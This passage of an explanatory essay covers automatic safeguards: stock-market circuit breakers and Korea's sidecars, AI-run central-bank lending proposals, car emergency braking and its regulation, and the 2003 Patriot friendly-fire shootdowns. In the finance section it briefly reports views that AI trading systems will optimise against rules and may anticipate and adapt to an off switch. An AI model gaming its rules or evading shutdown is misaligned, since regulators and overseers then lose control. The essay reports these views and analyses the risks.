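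Knight's staff had time to act but did not understand the fault. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but nobody treated them as alarms. During the episode, engineers removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working correctly, which switched on the old function there as well and made the problem worse.

The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to any system that could block orders. The firm ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. At the average rate these positions grew, they passed $2 million in less than a second, so an automatic stop at the limit would have prevented almost all of the loss. An SEC rule already required firms to have automatic limits of this kind, and the SEC fined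 Knight $12 million.

### How a threshold attracts prices

A share price, unlike the pressure in a reactor, can depend on where the threshold for automatic protection is, because traders know the threshold and act on it. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

Suppose an investor expects to lose an extra 4% if a halt begins before she can sell, and selling now costs her 0.5%. If the chance of a halt is 5%, waiting costs her 0.2% on average, so she waits. If the chance rises to 30%, waiting costs 1.2%, so she sells. Her sale pushes the price down and makes the halt more likely, which gives the next investor a reason to sell.

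*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market with a circuit breaker, in which optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. A borrower cannot cut her debt during a halt, however bad the news gets, so she has to sell beforehand, and the pessimists set the price. In the model, price swings grow drastically and trading surges as the market nears the threshold, and the paper reports that market data support these predictions. An earlier version (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) had already found that having a circuit breaker makes the market more likely to reach the price that triggers it.

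According to MIT Sloan, the model can simulate the same market with and without a halt, which isolates the halt's effect. Real markets don't allow this comparison, and prices usually swing more on bad days even without a halt.

China came close to a natural test of automatic trading halts in January 2016. From the start of the year, a 5% move in an index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index reached the 5% threshold in the early afternoon. After trading resumed, it reached 7% within minutes and the market closed. On 7 January the index reached both thresholds within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days.

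The thresholds were only two percentage points apart, compared with six in the United States. After the first halt, anyone still holding shares had good reason to fear being unable to sell them until the next day. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed the adjustment of prices and contributed to volatility. Each Chinese share also has its own daily price limits. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) looked at a small group of stocks that hit their upper limits during the collapse, and found that the pull of those limits grew six-fold as the index came within 3% of the halt threshold.

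Shanghai shares dropped more than 5% again on 11 January, after the rule had been removed, so the rule did not cause the whole fall. There is better evidence that the thresholds sped up the selling on the two days when the market approached them.

One possible remedy for the magnet effect is to hide the trigger for a halt or make it harder to predict. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* uses a mathematical model to propose basing halts on price volatility instead of the price level, which weakens the effect.

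### The case for halts

The American halts did not trip for 22 years, then tripped four times in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. ThinkAdvisor's *Stock Market Circuit Breakers* (2020) reports that after the first, Stacey Cunningham, then president of the New York Stock Exchange, said a halt slows trading for a few minutes so that investors can take in information and make decisions. She added, "This is operating as it's supposed to."

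The index did not reach the 13% threshold on any of the four days, although it closed about 12% down on 16 March. A working group of exchanges and trading firms reported in 2021 that the halts seemed to have calmed the market without causing harm, and recommended keeping the thresholds. Its members had helped to run the system they were judging, and four days is a small sample. Even so, there was no rush to the second threshold like the one in China, which suggests that the wide gap between the American thresholds matters. Hui Chen, the first author of the circuit-breaker model, asked whether so many pauses were necessary during "a major fundamental shock". The question is fair, because a pause can't change the bad news that is causing the fall.

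### Korea's record year

On 7 April 2025, as new American tariffs sent shares down around the world, automatic pauses stopped futures trading in Japan and some computerised trading in South Korea. In 2026 South Korea became the heaviest user of such pauses. Besides market-wide circuit breakers, it has a *sidecar*, which suspends program trading (computerised orders for many shares at once) for five minutes. On the main KOSPI market, the sidecar takes effect when index futures move 5% and stay there for a minute. Individual investors can keep trading during a sidecar.

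KOSPI had 49 sidecar pauses in 2026 by late September, compared with 26 in 2008, during the financial crisis (Im, *Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*, 2026). On 6 November, the index fell more than 8% within minutes of opening, and the exchange's tenth full circuit breaker of the year stopped trading for 20 minutes (The Korea Times, *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off*, 2026).

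The sidecar's current rules date from 2001, and its trigger level does not adjust when the market becomes more volatile. If daily price changes followed a bell curve, a move of 5% or more would happen about once in five years with a standard deviation of 1.5%, but about one day in ten with a standard deviation of 3%. Real markets have more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, but the comparison shows how higher volatility can make a rare emergency measure routine.

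In Lee (2026), *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*, critics argue that unfilled orders build up during the sidecar's five-minute pause and that investors rush to trade before it starts. On two consecutive days in late July, prices kept falling after the pause and triggered a full circuit breaker. Shin Se-don, an emeritus professor of economics, replied that the market had overheated and a correction was inevitable. He is probably right that a five-minute pause could not have prevented it, but that makes the pause hard to justify as protection against such falls.

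The secondary KOSDAQ market had a sidecar pause and then a circuit breaker on 15 October, and the next day it rebounded so sharply that a sidecar paused program buying, according to The Korea Times' *KRX issues buy-side sidecar amid KOSDAQ's sharp increase* (2026). The halt may have interrupted a panic, or prices may just have been swinging widely in both directions. The United States dropped its sidecar in 1999 after the SEC found that such halts could interfere with price setting. Hong Kong uses a milder mechanism that lets a stock keep trading within a price band for five minutes.

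### Proposals for automatic official intervention

A halt stops trading but supplies no money. In a financial crisis, banks sell assets and hoard cash because they fear that others will do so first. Central banks usually respond by lending, but officials decide on the loans case by case, which takes time. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, argue that AI systems trading for banks could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours, and doubt that people could supervise a response at that speed.

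Under one of their proposals, the central bank would commit in advance to lend when market indicators reached set thresholds, without human approval at that moment. Collateral rules, also fixed in advance, would protect the central bank and discourage banks from taking extra risks because they expected help. The commitment is meant to reduce selling even before any lending happens, because a bank's AI system that expects prompt lending has less reason to sell before others do.

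This could partly reverse the magnet effect, because a trader near a halt threshold will soon lose the chance to sell, while a bank near a lending threshold will soon gain access to cash. But a firm that would profit from the loans might try to push the indicator past the threshold. Danielsson and Uthemann themselves warn that AI will help firms optimise against the rules that apply to them.

Under their second, much more ambitious proposal, a central bank's own AI would watch for weaknesses, simulate responses by querying private firms' AI systems, and carry out the best intervention, either by itself or under human supervision. The intervention would not be fixed in advance. Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will probably need both.

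Their own account of crises gives a reason to prefer a fixed lending rule to a central bank's AI. They argue that AI is least reliable when the decisions matter most, because each crisis differs from earlier ones and the data needed to understand it arrive too late. That objection applies to a central bank's AI as much as to a private one. A fixed rule could also be wrong, but people could examine it beforehand and limit how much it lends.

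Danielsson (2025), in *AI and financial stability*, also doubts that an off switch for AI trading systems would work as a trading halt does. Firms will depend on these systems to function, so shutting them down might cause more disruption than it prevents, and the systems may anticipate the shutdown and adapt to it.

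## Cars: automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is the protective device that people are most likely to own. It applies a car's brakes when a crash is imminent and the driver has not braked hard enough. About 90% of new light vehicles built for the US market in 2022 had some form of it, according to *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American car-safety regulator. AEB prevents harm by stopping the car, much as a trading halt stops trading, but the traffic behind keeps moving and may hit the car.

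### From detection to braking

Most systems use radar, a camera or both. Radar sends out radio waves and measures an object's distance from the delay of the echo and its closing speed from the change in the echo's frequency. It works in the dark but gives little information about an object's shape or height. A camera is better at telling a car from a road sign and at identifying which lane the car is in, but it must estimate distance from images and sees less at night.

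Software tracks each object and predicts whether the car will hit it. If so, it calculates the *time to collision*, which is the distance divided by the closing speed, much like the tau that TCAS uses for aircraft. A car travelling at 30 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 60 metres away has two seconds. The software can also calculate this time from how fast the object's image grows on a camera, without knowing the distance. If the image widens by 5% in a tenth of a second, the object is about two seconds away.

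Automatic emergency braking acts when the time to collision falls below a setpoint that varies with speed. The system first warns the driver with a sound and a light. If the driver does nothing, the system applies the brakes, and if the driver brakes too gently, it adds force. Some designs brake lightly before they brake hard.

A car braking at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* stops in a distance of *v*² / 2*a*. At 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour) and 8 metres per second squared, which is hard braking on a dry road, that is about 56 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels another 45 metres before braking, for a total of about 101. If AEB takes 0.3 seconds to confirm the object and build up brake pressure, it adds only 9 metres, for a total of about 65. With a stationary car 80 metres ahead, the automatic system stops in time, while the driver hits the car at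 about 66 kilometres an hour.

| Closing speed | Braking distance | Distance with a 1.5-second reaction | Time to collision when braking must start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (22 mph) | 6 m | 21 m | 0.6 s |
| 20 m/s (45 mph) | 25 m | 55 m | 1.3 s |
| 30 m/s (67 mph) | 56 m | 101 m | 1.9 s |
| 40 m/s (89 mph) | 100 m | 160 m | 2.5 s |

### Why higher speed means weaker evidence

The last column grows in proportion to speed, because the time to collision at the last moment when braking can still prevent a crash is *v* / 2*a*. At motorway speed the system must start braking three times as early as in town, with the object nine times as far away.

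Distance makes it harder to tell whether an object is in the car's path. On a bend with a radius of 500 metres, the road curves away from a straight line by about 4 centimetres over 6 metres, but by 3.1 metres over 56 metres. That is almost the width of a lane, so a car parked on the hard shoulder can be straight ahead even though the road curves past it. Distant objects also look smaller. A car 1.8 metres wide fills about 17 degrees of a camera's view at 6 metres and less than 2 degrees at 56.

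The driver may also be about to steer. Moving 2 metres sideways at 5 metres per second squared takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 10 metres per second, the system can wait to brake until 0.6 seconds before impact, when it is too late to steer and a crash is nearly certain without braking. At 30 metres per second, it has to brake a full second before it is too late to steer. Many drivers who approach a slower car quickly and then change lanes are still behind it at that point.

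A designer can have the system wait for better evidence before braking and accept a crash at lower speed. A car travelling at 62 mph that starts braking 0.9 seconds before it would hit a stationary car still hits it at about 43 mph. Braking removes about half of the car's kinetic energy before impact, which can save a life.

In track tests, automatic emergency braking has improved but has struggled at higher speeds. *Automatic Emergency Braking*, from the American motoring club AAA, reports that 2024 models avoided every collision at speeds up to 35 mph, while models from 2017 and 2018 avoided 51%. In AAA's *Progression of Automatic Emergency Braking Technology* (2024), three of four cars also avoided a collision at 45 mph, but none of those three did at 55 mph.

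### What AEB prevents on real roads

The largest studies come from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data and the nonprofit MITRE Corporation analyses it. The partnership's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) used equipment records from nine carmakers for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. MITRE matched these with police crash reports from 16 states, which included 7.7 million of the vehicles.

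Police reports do not show how far each car was driven, so the analysts used how often a car was hit from behind as a measure of its exposure to traffic. They compared this with how often the same kind of car ran into the vehicle in front. The study found that AEB cut these front-to-rear crashes by 49.1%. For example, if cars without AEB hit the vehicle in front 1,000 times for every 1,000 times they were hit from behind, cars with AEB would do so only 509 times. The analysts also adjusted for factors such as the driver's age, alcohol, weather and speed limit.

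| Front-to-rear crashes | Reduction with AEB | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 49.1% | 48.5–49.7% |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 53.8–56.8% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 36.2–46.9% |

The reduction for all crashes rose from 45.5% in 2015–2017 models to 51.6% in 2021–2023 models. The reductions for injury crashes also rose, but not by enough to rule out chance. The smaller benefit in the worst crashes is probably related to speed, since AEB is less able to prevent crashes at speeds that kill.

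This method assumes that AEB does not affect how often a car is hit from behind. If false braking caused more of these crashes, the method would count them as a sign of more driving and overstate AEB's benefit. If AEB raised the number of such crashes by 5%, the true reduction would be about 46.6% instead of 49.1%. A separate PARTS study avoided the assumption by using the mileage of individual vehicles. It estimated a 50% reduction, against 48% from the crash-based method, according to NHTSA's *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*. If AEB had caused a large increase in cars being hit from behind, the mileage-based estimate would have been lower than the crash-based one, so any such effect is probably small on average.

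PARTS also knew only whether a car left the factory with AEB. Some drivers will have switched it off, so the benefit when it is on is probably somewhat larger than PARTS estimated.

The insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found similar results in its own data. NHTSA cites an IIHS estimate that automatic emergency braking reduces front-to-rear crashes by 50%. For pickup trucks, IIHS found a 43% reduction in rear-end crash rates in 25 states between 2017 and 2020, according to F&I Magazine's *Automatic Brakes Cut Crashes, Studies Say*.

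The results for pedestrians are much weaker. PARTS measured an 8.5% reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. IIHS had estimated a 25% to 27% reduction in pedestrian crashes, but found no clear benefit on unlit roads at night. In the United States, 77% of pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

AEB does little about some other dangers. Automotive Fleet reported in November 2026 that AAA had tested four 2026 models at intersections. All four avoided the collisions in standard test scenarios, but three failed to avoid a crash when another vehicle turned into their path. The latest PARTS study, published in August 2026 and summarised in MITRE's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, covers how performance varies with drivers, roads and weather, but gives no new overall figure.

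### Phantom braking

Drivers call a false trip *phantom braking*. It can happen when a steel plate in the road, a bridge or a low-hanging traffic light returns a radar echo as strong as a stopped car's, or when a camera mistakes a shadow or a picture on a lorry for an obstacle. Software can also recognise a real car but place it in the wrong lane, or fail to predict that a turning car will be out of the way in time.

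Designers can reduce these errors by requiring the radar and camera to agree, which is two-out-of-two voting, as in the reactor table. The system then misses more real hazards, because it won't brake unless both sensors detect the hazard. Some older systems ignored most stationary objects at high speed, since nearly all of them were signs, bridges and parked cars. Such a system may not brake for a fire engine stopped in the lane.

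NHTSA opened two large investigations in February 2022, one of them into about 416,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022, after 354 complaints in nine months. Owners described sudden braking at motorway speed, sometimes several times in one drive, while they were using driver-assistance features such as cruise control. The case is therefore broader than AEB, because cruise control can also brake the car. NHTSA knew of no crashes or injuries when it began, and complaints had reached 758 by May 2022. Tesla had stopped fitting radar to these models in North America in May 2021, and the timing suggests, but does not prove, a connection with the braking.

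The other investigation covered 1.7 million Honda Accords and CR-Vs. NHTSA had received 278 complaints, six of which alleged crashes with minor injuries. In April 2024 the agency widened the investigation to about 3 million vehicles and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can seek a recall. By then it had reports of 47 crashes and 93 injuries. Honda told NHTSA that some customers might not have understood the system's limits. Neither investigation had led to a recall by the end of 2024.

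Other cases did end in recalls. In 2019 Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars because their automatic braking systems could brake for obstacles that did not exist. In October 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false warnings and unexpected braking, and fixed the fault with another update.

Complaint counts are a poor measure of how often false braking happens, because most drivers never complain to a regulator and publicity prompts more complaints. The complaints do show that the problem affects several manufacturers and more than one kind of sensor.

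### Why a false stop is not harmless

Stopping is usually safe for a car in town with nobody close behind, but stopping in a motorway lane is not, as driverless cars that have stopped in traffic also show. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, 30 metres apart, and the first brakes at 8 metres per second squared for no reason. The second driver reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard. By then the first car is 12 metres per second slower, and the gap closes at that rate. The second car hits the first about 3.25 seconds after the first began braking, at a relative speed of 43 kilometres an hour.

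If the false braking instead lasts only one second, the first car slows to 22 metres per second and holds that speed. The second car, after the same delay and with the same hard braking, matches that speed with 18 metres to spare. So limiting how long or how hard a system can brake on doubtful evidence prevents much of the harm from its mistakes. The driver could also cut the braking short by pressing the accelerator, but 25 of 32 people in a simulator study by Paula and colleagues did not.

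False stops are likely to outnumber real emergencies because real emergencies are rare. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and light vehicles were in nearly 2.2 million rear-end crashes in 2019, or about one for every 1.4 million miles. At 12,000 miles a year, an average driver would run into the car in front about once in 110 years. A system that braked hard by mistake once in 100,000 miles would make about 14 false stops for every crash that would otherwise have happened.

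AEB can still be worthwhile despite these false stops. If one in a hundred got the car hit from behind, the 14 would cause 0.14 crashes, while AEB would prevent about half a crash. The Honda figures also suggest a net benefit. Three million cars, each driving 12,000 miles a year, would have about 26,000 rear-end crashes annually without AEB, and a system of average quality would prevent about 13,000 of them. Even if only one in a hundred crashes caused by false braking were reported to NHTSA, the 47 reports would imply 4,700 such crashes over several years.

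Regulators still have reason to consider false stops, even if the system is beneficial on average. A false stop can injure people in another car who never chose the technology. An average benefit also does not excuse a fault that the manufacturer could have fixed without losing necessary stops. And drivers who lose trust in the system may turn it off and lose its protection.

### The 2024 rule

AEB first spread through a voluntary 2016 agreement, in which 20 carmakers promised IIHS and NHTSA that they would fit it to nearly all their light vehicles. They met the last target this year, according to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026). The standard was low, since a system qualified if it cut the car's speed by 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. NHTSA points out that the vast majority of deaths and injuries occur at speeds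 above 25 mph, and 38% of fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 were on roads with a limit of 65 mph or more.

Congress ordered a binding rule in 2021. NHTSA issued it in May 2024 as Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127, or FMVSS 127, for new cars and light trucks of up to 10,000 pounds. Most manufacturers had until 1 September 2029 to comply. It has these main requirements:

- **Avoiding contact.** In track tests the car must not touch the vehicle ahead. The tests go up to 50 mph with no braking by the driver, and up to 62 mph when the driver brakes but not hard enough. It must also avoid pedestrians, both in daylight and in darkness.
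- **Activation range.** Above about 6 mph, the system must brake for an imminent crash with a vehicle at speeds up to 90 mph, and with a pedestrian up to 45 mph. At the higher speeds it has to brake but need not prevent the crash.
- **False activation.** At 50 mph, the car must pass over a steel plate and between two parked cars without the system adding braking of 0.25 *g* or more. NHTSA runs the tests with and without the driver braking.
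- **Switching off.** Manufacturers may not fit a control whose only purpose is to turn AEB off, except for law enforcement. A setting that turns it off as a side effect, such as a towing mode, is allowed.
- **Faults.** The car must show the driver a warning if the system stops working properly.

NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent 24,321 injuries a year. It put the cost at about $354 million a year, mostly for software, because only about 5% of vehicles would need another sensor. It estimated that each equivalent life saved would cost $550,000 to $680,000, far below the $11.6 million at which it values a life. Most new cars already had AEB, so these gains come from improving it.

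The false-activation tests are the weakest part of the rule. Their two scenarios can catch a system that confuses a steel plate with a car, but they cannot measure how often it brakes by mistake on ordinary roads. A system with one false stop in 100,000 miles would almost certainly pass. NHTSA considered requiring documents on the design process or stored data about activations instead, but kept the track tests. The rule is therefore much stricter about failures to brake than about braking by mistake.

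The restriction on switching off AEB gives the system more authority over the driver. It makes sense if drivers mostly turn AEB off out of annoyance and then forget to turn it back on. But it also removes the simplest remedy for an owner whose car keeps braking when there is no hazard.

### The carmakers' challenge

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, asked NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024. It objected mainly to the requirement that cars avoid contact at up to 62 mph, which it called practically impossible with available technology. It also told Congress that cars would have to brake far earlier than drivers expect, and that other cars would run into them from behind. The Alliance preferred a standard like Europe's, which accepts a slower crash in some conditions.

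NHTSA had answered much of this in the rule. In its tests, many 2019 and 2020 models repeatedly avoided a collision at speeds higher than its existing test procedures required. It had also given automakers five years instead of the three or four it first proposed, so that the technology could mature. In November 2024 the agency granted parts of the petitions but left the rule largely unchanged (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, 2026). John Bozzella, the Alliance's president, called it "a disastrous decision" that would frustrate drivers, make cars more expensive and do little for safety.

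The Alliance challenged the rule in the federal appeals court in Washington on 17 January 2025, three days before the Trump administration took office and ordered a review of recent regulations. In February the court granted the government's unopposed request to put the case on hold, and it was still on hold in April 2026.

The objection about early braking has a sound basis. At 62 mph, a car has to start braking about 1.7 seconds before it would hit a stationary vehicle. The driver then still has 0.8 seconds in which to steer around it, and some drivers will be about to do so. False trips will therefore be harder to avoid, but this doesn't establish how many there will be. Better sensors could keep them rare, and the carmakers have published no figures showing that the added crashes would outweigh the lives saved. The PARTS results also cast doubt on their claim that the rule would hardly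 improve safety, because newer and better systems prevented more crashes.

### The proposed delay to 2031

On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed to give most manufacturers until 1 September 2031 to comply, and small-volume ones until 1 September 2032. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* attributes the proposed extension to preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said, "The technology has not progressed as much as expected." The proposal also clarifies how far test speeds may vary and adds procedures for checking that a car detects its own AEB faults.

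The announcement does not change the 62 mph requirement, but NHTSA is asking for comments and data on whether the rule is practicable, how often systems brake when there is no hazard, and how dangerous unexpected braking is. The public has 60 days to respond once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the responses could support a weaker rule later.

Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety organisations and insurers, calls the delay unnecessary and opposes weakening the rule in its *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026). The group finds it remarkable that an industry already fitting some form of AEB to 90% of new cars could not meet the requirements by 2029. It also finds the delay hard to reconcile with the government's effort to speed up deployment of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking.

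The 90% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of those systems only had to meet the voluntary agreement's low standard. Stopping from 62 mph takes about six times the distance needed from 25 mph. But if the rule would save 362 lives a year, as NHTSA estimates, a two-year delay would mean more than 700 additional deaths, minus the lives carmakers would save without the rule and those they would have failed to save by 2029 even with it.

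NHTSA could have asked for data on false braking before it set the 62 mph requirement. Applying the decision rule requires both the chance that a braking event is false and the harm false braking does, and nobody has published either for ordinary driving. Carmakers are best placed to supply these figures because many new cars send them records of hard braking. PARTS, which has already used vehicle mileage and telematics data to estimate the benefit of AEB, could collect the braking records without revealing which company's cars brake by mistake most often.

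## Missile defence: automatic engagement and the 2003 Patriot shootdowns

A car that brakes by mistake risks a rear-end collision, but a missile-defence system that fires by mistake can kill the crew of a friendly aircraft. Failing to fire can lose a ship or a barracks, so neither firing nor holding fire is a safe default. The enemy also tries to leave as little warning as possible. For these reasons, armed forces run some of these weapons in supervised automatic mode, in which the machine fires unless a person stops it.

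### How much warning a crew gets

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile below the horizon. If the antenna is 15 metres above the water and the missile is flying at 5 metres, the radar can first detect it about 25 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, slightly below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 84 seconds later. At 900 metres per second, it arrives in 28 seconds. In that time the crew has to notice it, decide what it is and launch an interceptor, which needs time to reach it.

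The last defence on many warships is Phalanx, a radar-guided gun with an effective range of about 1.5 kilometres. The slower missile covers that distance in 5 seconds and the faster one in less than 2. If a sailor took two seconds to approve each burst, the slower missile would cross 40% of that distance before the gun first fired.

A battery has a little more time against ballistic missiles, which a rocket launches upwards and which then fall along an arc. One with a range of 150 kilometres stays in the air for about three minutes and comes down at roughly 1.2 kilometres per second. Suppose the battery has a firm track when the missile is 60 kilometres away and must hit it at least 15 kilometres out. The missile covers those 45 kilometres in about 37 seconds. An interceptor averaging one kilometre per second needs 15 seconds to reach it, which leaves about 22 seconds for the decision, enough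 to press a button but very little to find out that the radar is wrong.

### What the crew sets and what the machine decides

Phalanx is the simplest of the three main American systems. In automatic mode it searches for objects, picks one, tracks it, fires up to 75 rounds a second, checks whether the target is still coming and moves on to the next. It mostly tests whether an object is moving fast enough and heading for the ship, and it doesn't check whether the object is friendly.

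Aegis, the combat system on American cruisers and destroyers, links a radar to long-range missiles. Its crew writes rules in advance that describe a threat by its speed, height, direction, distance and identification. In most modes a person must act before each launch. In auto-special mode, the system launches at anything that meets the active rules.

A Patriot battery is land-based and has a radar, a control station and launchers. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the system's two modes. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot won't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years when the paper was published.

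| System in its automatic mode | What the crew sets beforehand | What the machine then decides | How the crew can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Whether the mode is on; limits on a target's speed and course | Which object to shoot at, when to start and when to stop | A hold-fire control |
| Aegis | The rules that define a threat, and which rules are active | Which tracks meet the rules, and when to launch | A key that blocks all launches, or switching the rules off |
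| Patriot | The mode for each kind of threat; whether launchers are ready or on standby | What kind of object a track is, and when to launch | Halting the engagement, or aborting the interceptor in flight |

Phalanx's short range limits its mistakes but does not prevent them. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile flew towards the battleship USS Missouri, which released chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Four rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died.

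Leaving an automatic gun off can do more harm than leaving it on. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly fired two missiles at the frigate USS Stark. The crew had left the ship's Phalanx gun on standby, so it did not fire, and 37 sailors died. This was a missed trip, and it happened because the crew had not let the gun fire on its own.

### From Safeguard to Patriot

Patriot's automatic mode derives from a system built for a different kind of war. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the company had adapted Patriot's engagement logic from Safeguard, the first operational American system for shooting down ballistic missiles, which was deployed only briefly in the 1970s. Once Safeguard's operators gave permission to start, the computer controlled the battle, which Hawley calls a reasonable choice for the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Almost anything coming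 down there would have been a warhead, and a mistaken shot would have mattered little compared with the attack itself.

Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley took part in studies of the system from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. He and his colleagues concluded that its logic was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The Army initially told crews not to use the automatic mode. The mode stayed in the software because it already existed and might help in a mass attack during the Cold War.

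From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to hit short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews used it against Iraqi Scuds. They switched to automatic mode because semi-automatic was too slow. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft during that war, but no Patriot shot one down.

In Patriot's best-known failure of 1991, the system did not engage an incoming Scud. Its control computer counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to seconds with a slightly rounded number. After about 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time, so the software looked for the missile in the wrong part of the sky. The Scud hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The corrected software arrived the next day.

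The Army took the war as proof that the automatic mode worked. According to Hawley, it then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. In 1992 he wrote a paper on the known problems of supervising automated systems and argued for caution, without success. MCAS gained authority over the Boeing 737 MAX when engineers changed its software, but Patriot gained much of its authority when users came to rely on a mode that the first crews had been ordered not to use.

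### The Tornado and the F/A-18

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted up to 40 American Patriot fire units and 22 from four allied countries in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The units were assigned to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The board counted eight successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage. The task was easier because the missiles were slower than the Scuds of 1991 and did not break up in flight. It was harder because they had a short range and had to be hit high up in case they carried chemicals.

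Early on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The crew fired, killing both men on board. An aircraft descending towards an airfield near a battery can look like a missile diving at the battery's radar. British investigators found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad because they covered types from around the world, not only those Iraq might have. The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew could not check the classification against a wider picture of the air traffic.

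The battery also sent the aircraft a coded radio query through the identification friend or foe (IFF) system and got no answer. A friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, but transponders fail, so a missing answer doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile. The Defense Science Board found that IFF had "performed very poorly" in Iraq, as it already had in many training exercises.

After the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before each shot. They did not take the batteries out of automatic mode. Instead, they had crews put the launchers on standby, so that the software could pick a target but nothing could leave the tube. Hawley describes what happened under that arrangement on 2 April:

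1. Electromagnetic interference made a Patriot radar report a ballistic missile that did not exist.
2. The officer directing the battalion, who wanted to be prepared, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it became ready.
4. The interceptor, a newer type that finds its target with its own radar seeker, searched for the missile near the end of its flight.
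5. It found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and destroyed it, killing the pilot.

The officer either had not known that the batteries were in automatic mode or had forgotten. Standby was meant to add a human decision, but it had in effect become the only one, so an order to get ready also allowed the batteries to fire.

In his earlier account, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), Hawley says the system misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. In the later version, the aircraft was simply in the wrong place, and he doubts that the crew knew they had fired at an aircraft.

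An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor after launch. Hawley thought this unfair. The crews in both incidents had done what the Army trained them to do, and the board already knew the outcome when it judged the officer.

After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force, which controls the airspace where Patriot operates, barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. Getting approval from another headquarters would often take longer than a ballistic missile allows, so the rule removed most of Patriot's protection against missiles as well as the danger to friendly aircraft. Iraq fired no more missiles at the defended areas, which Hawley attributes to luck. He reported in 2017 that similar restrictions still applied.

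### Four thousand friendly flights for every missile

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 allied flights during the 30 days of the war, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. With more than 4,000 allied flights per missile, a large share of the alarms from even a very accurate classifier will be false, which is known as the base-rate problem.

If the software misread one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would create about four false missiles. With the nine real ones, it would report about 13, of which four, or 31%, would be friendly. If *f* is the fraction of flights that the software misreads, and it catches every real missile, the friendly share is:

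41,000*f* / (41,000*f* + 9)

| Friendly flights misread | Expected false missiles | Friendly share of all apparent missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% |
| 1 in 20,500 | 2 | 18% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% |

The third row matches the actual record of two friendly aircraft in 11 American engagements. For only 1% of engagements to involve friendly aircraft, the software could misidentify at most about one flight in 450,000.

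If the enemy had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, with the same air traffic and an error rate of one in 10,000, the same four mistakes would have made up less than half a percent of all apparent missiles. The logic that suited Safeguard became dangerous over Iraq because missiles there were rare and aircraft were common.

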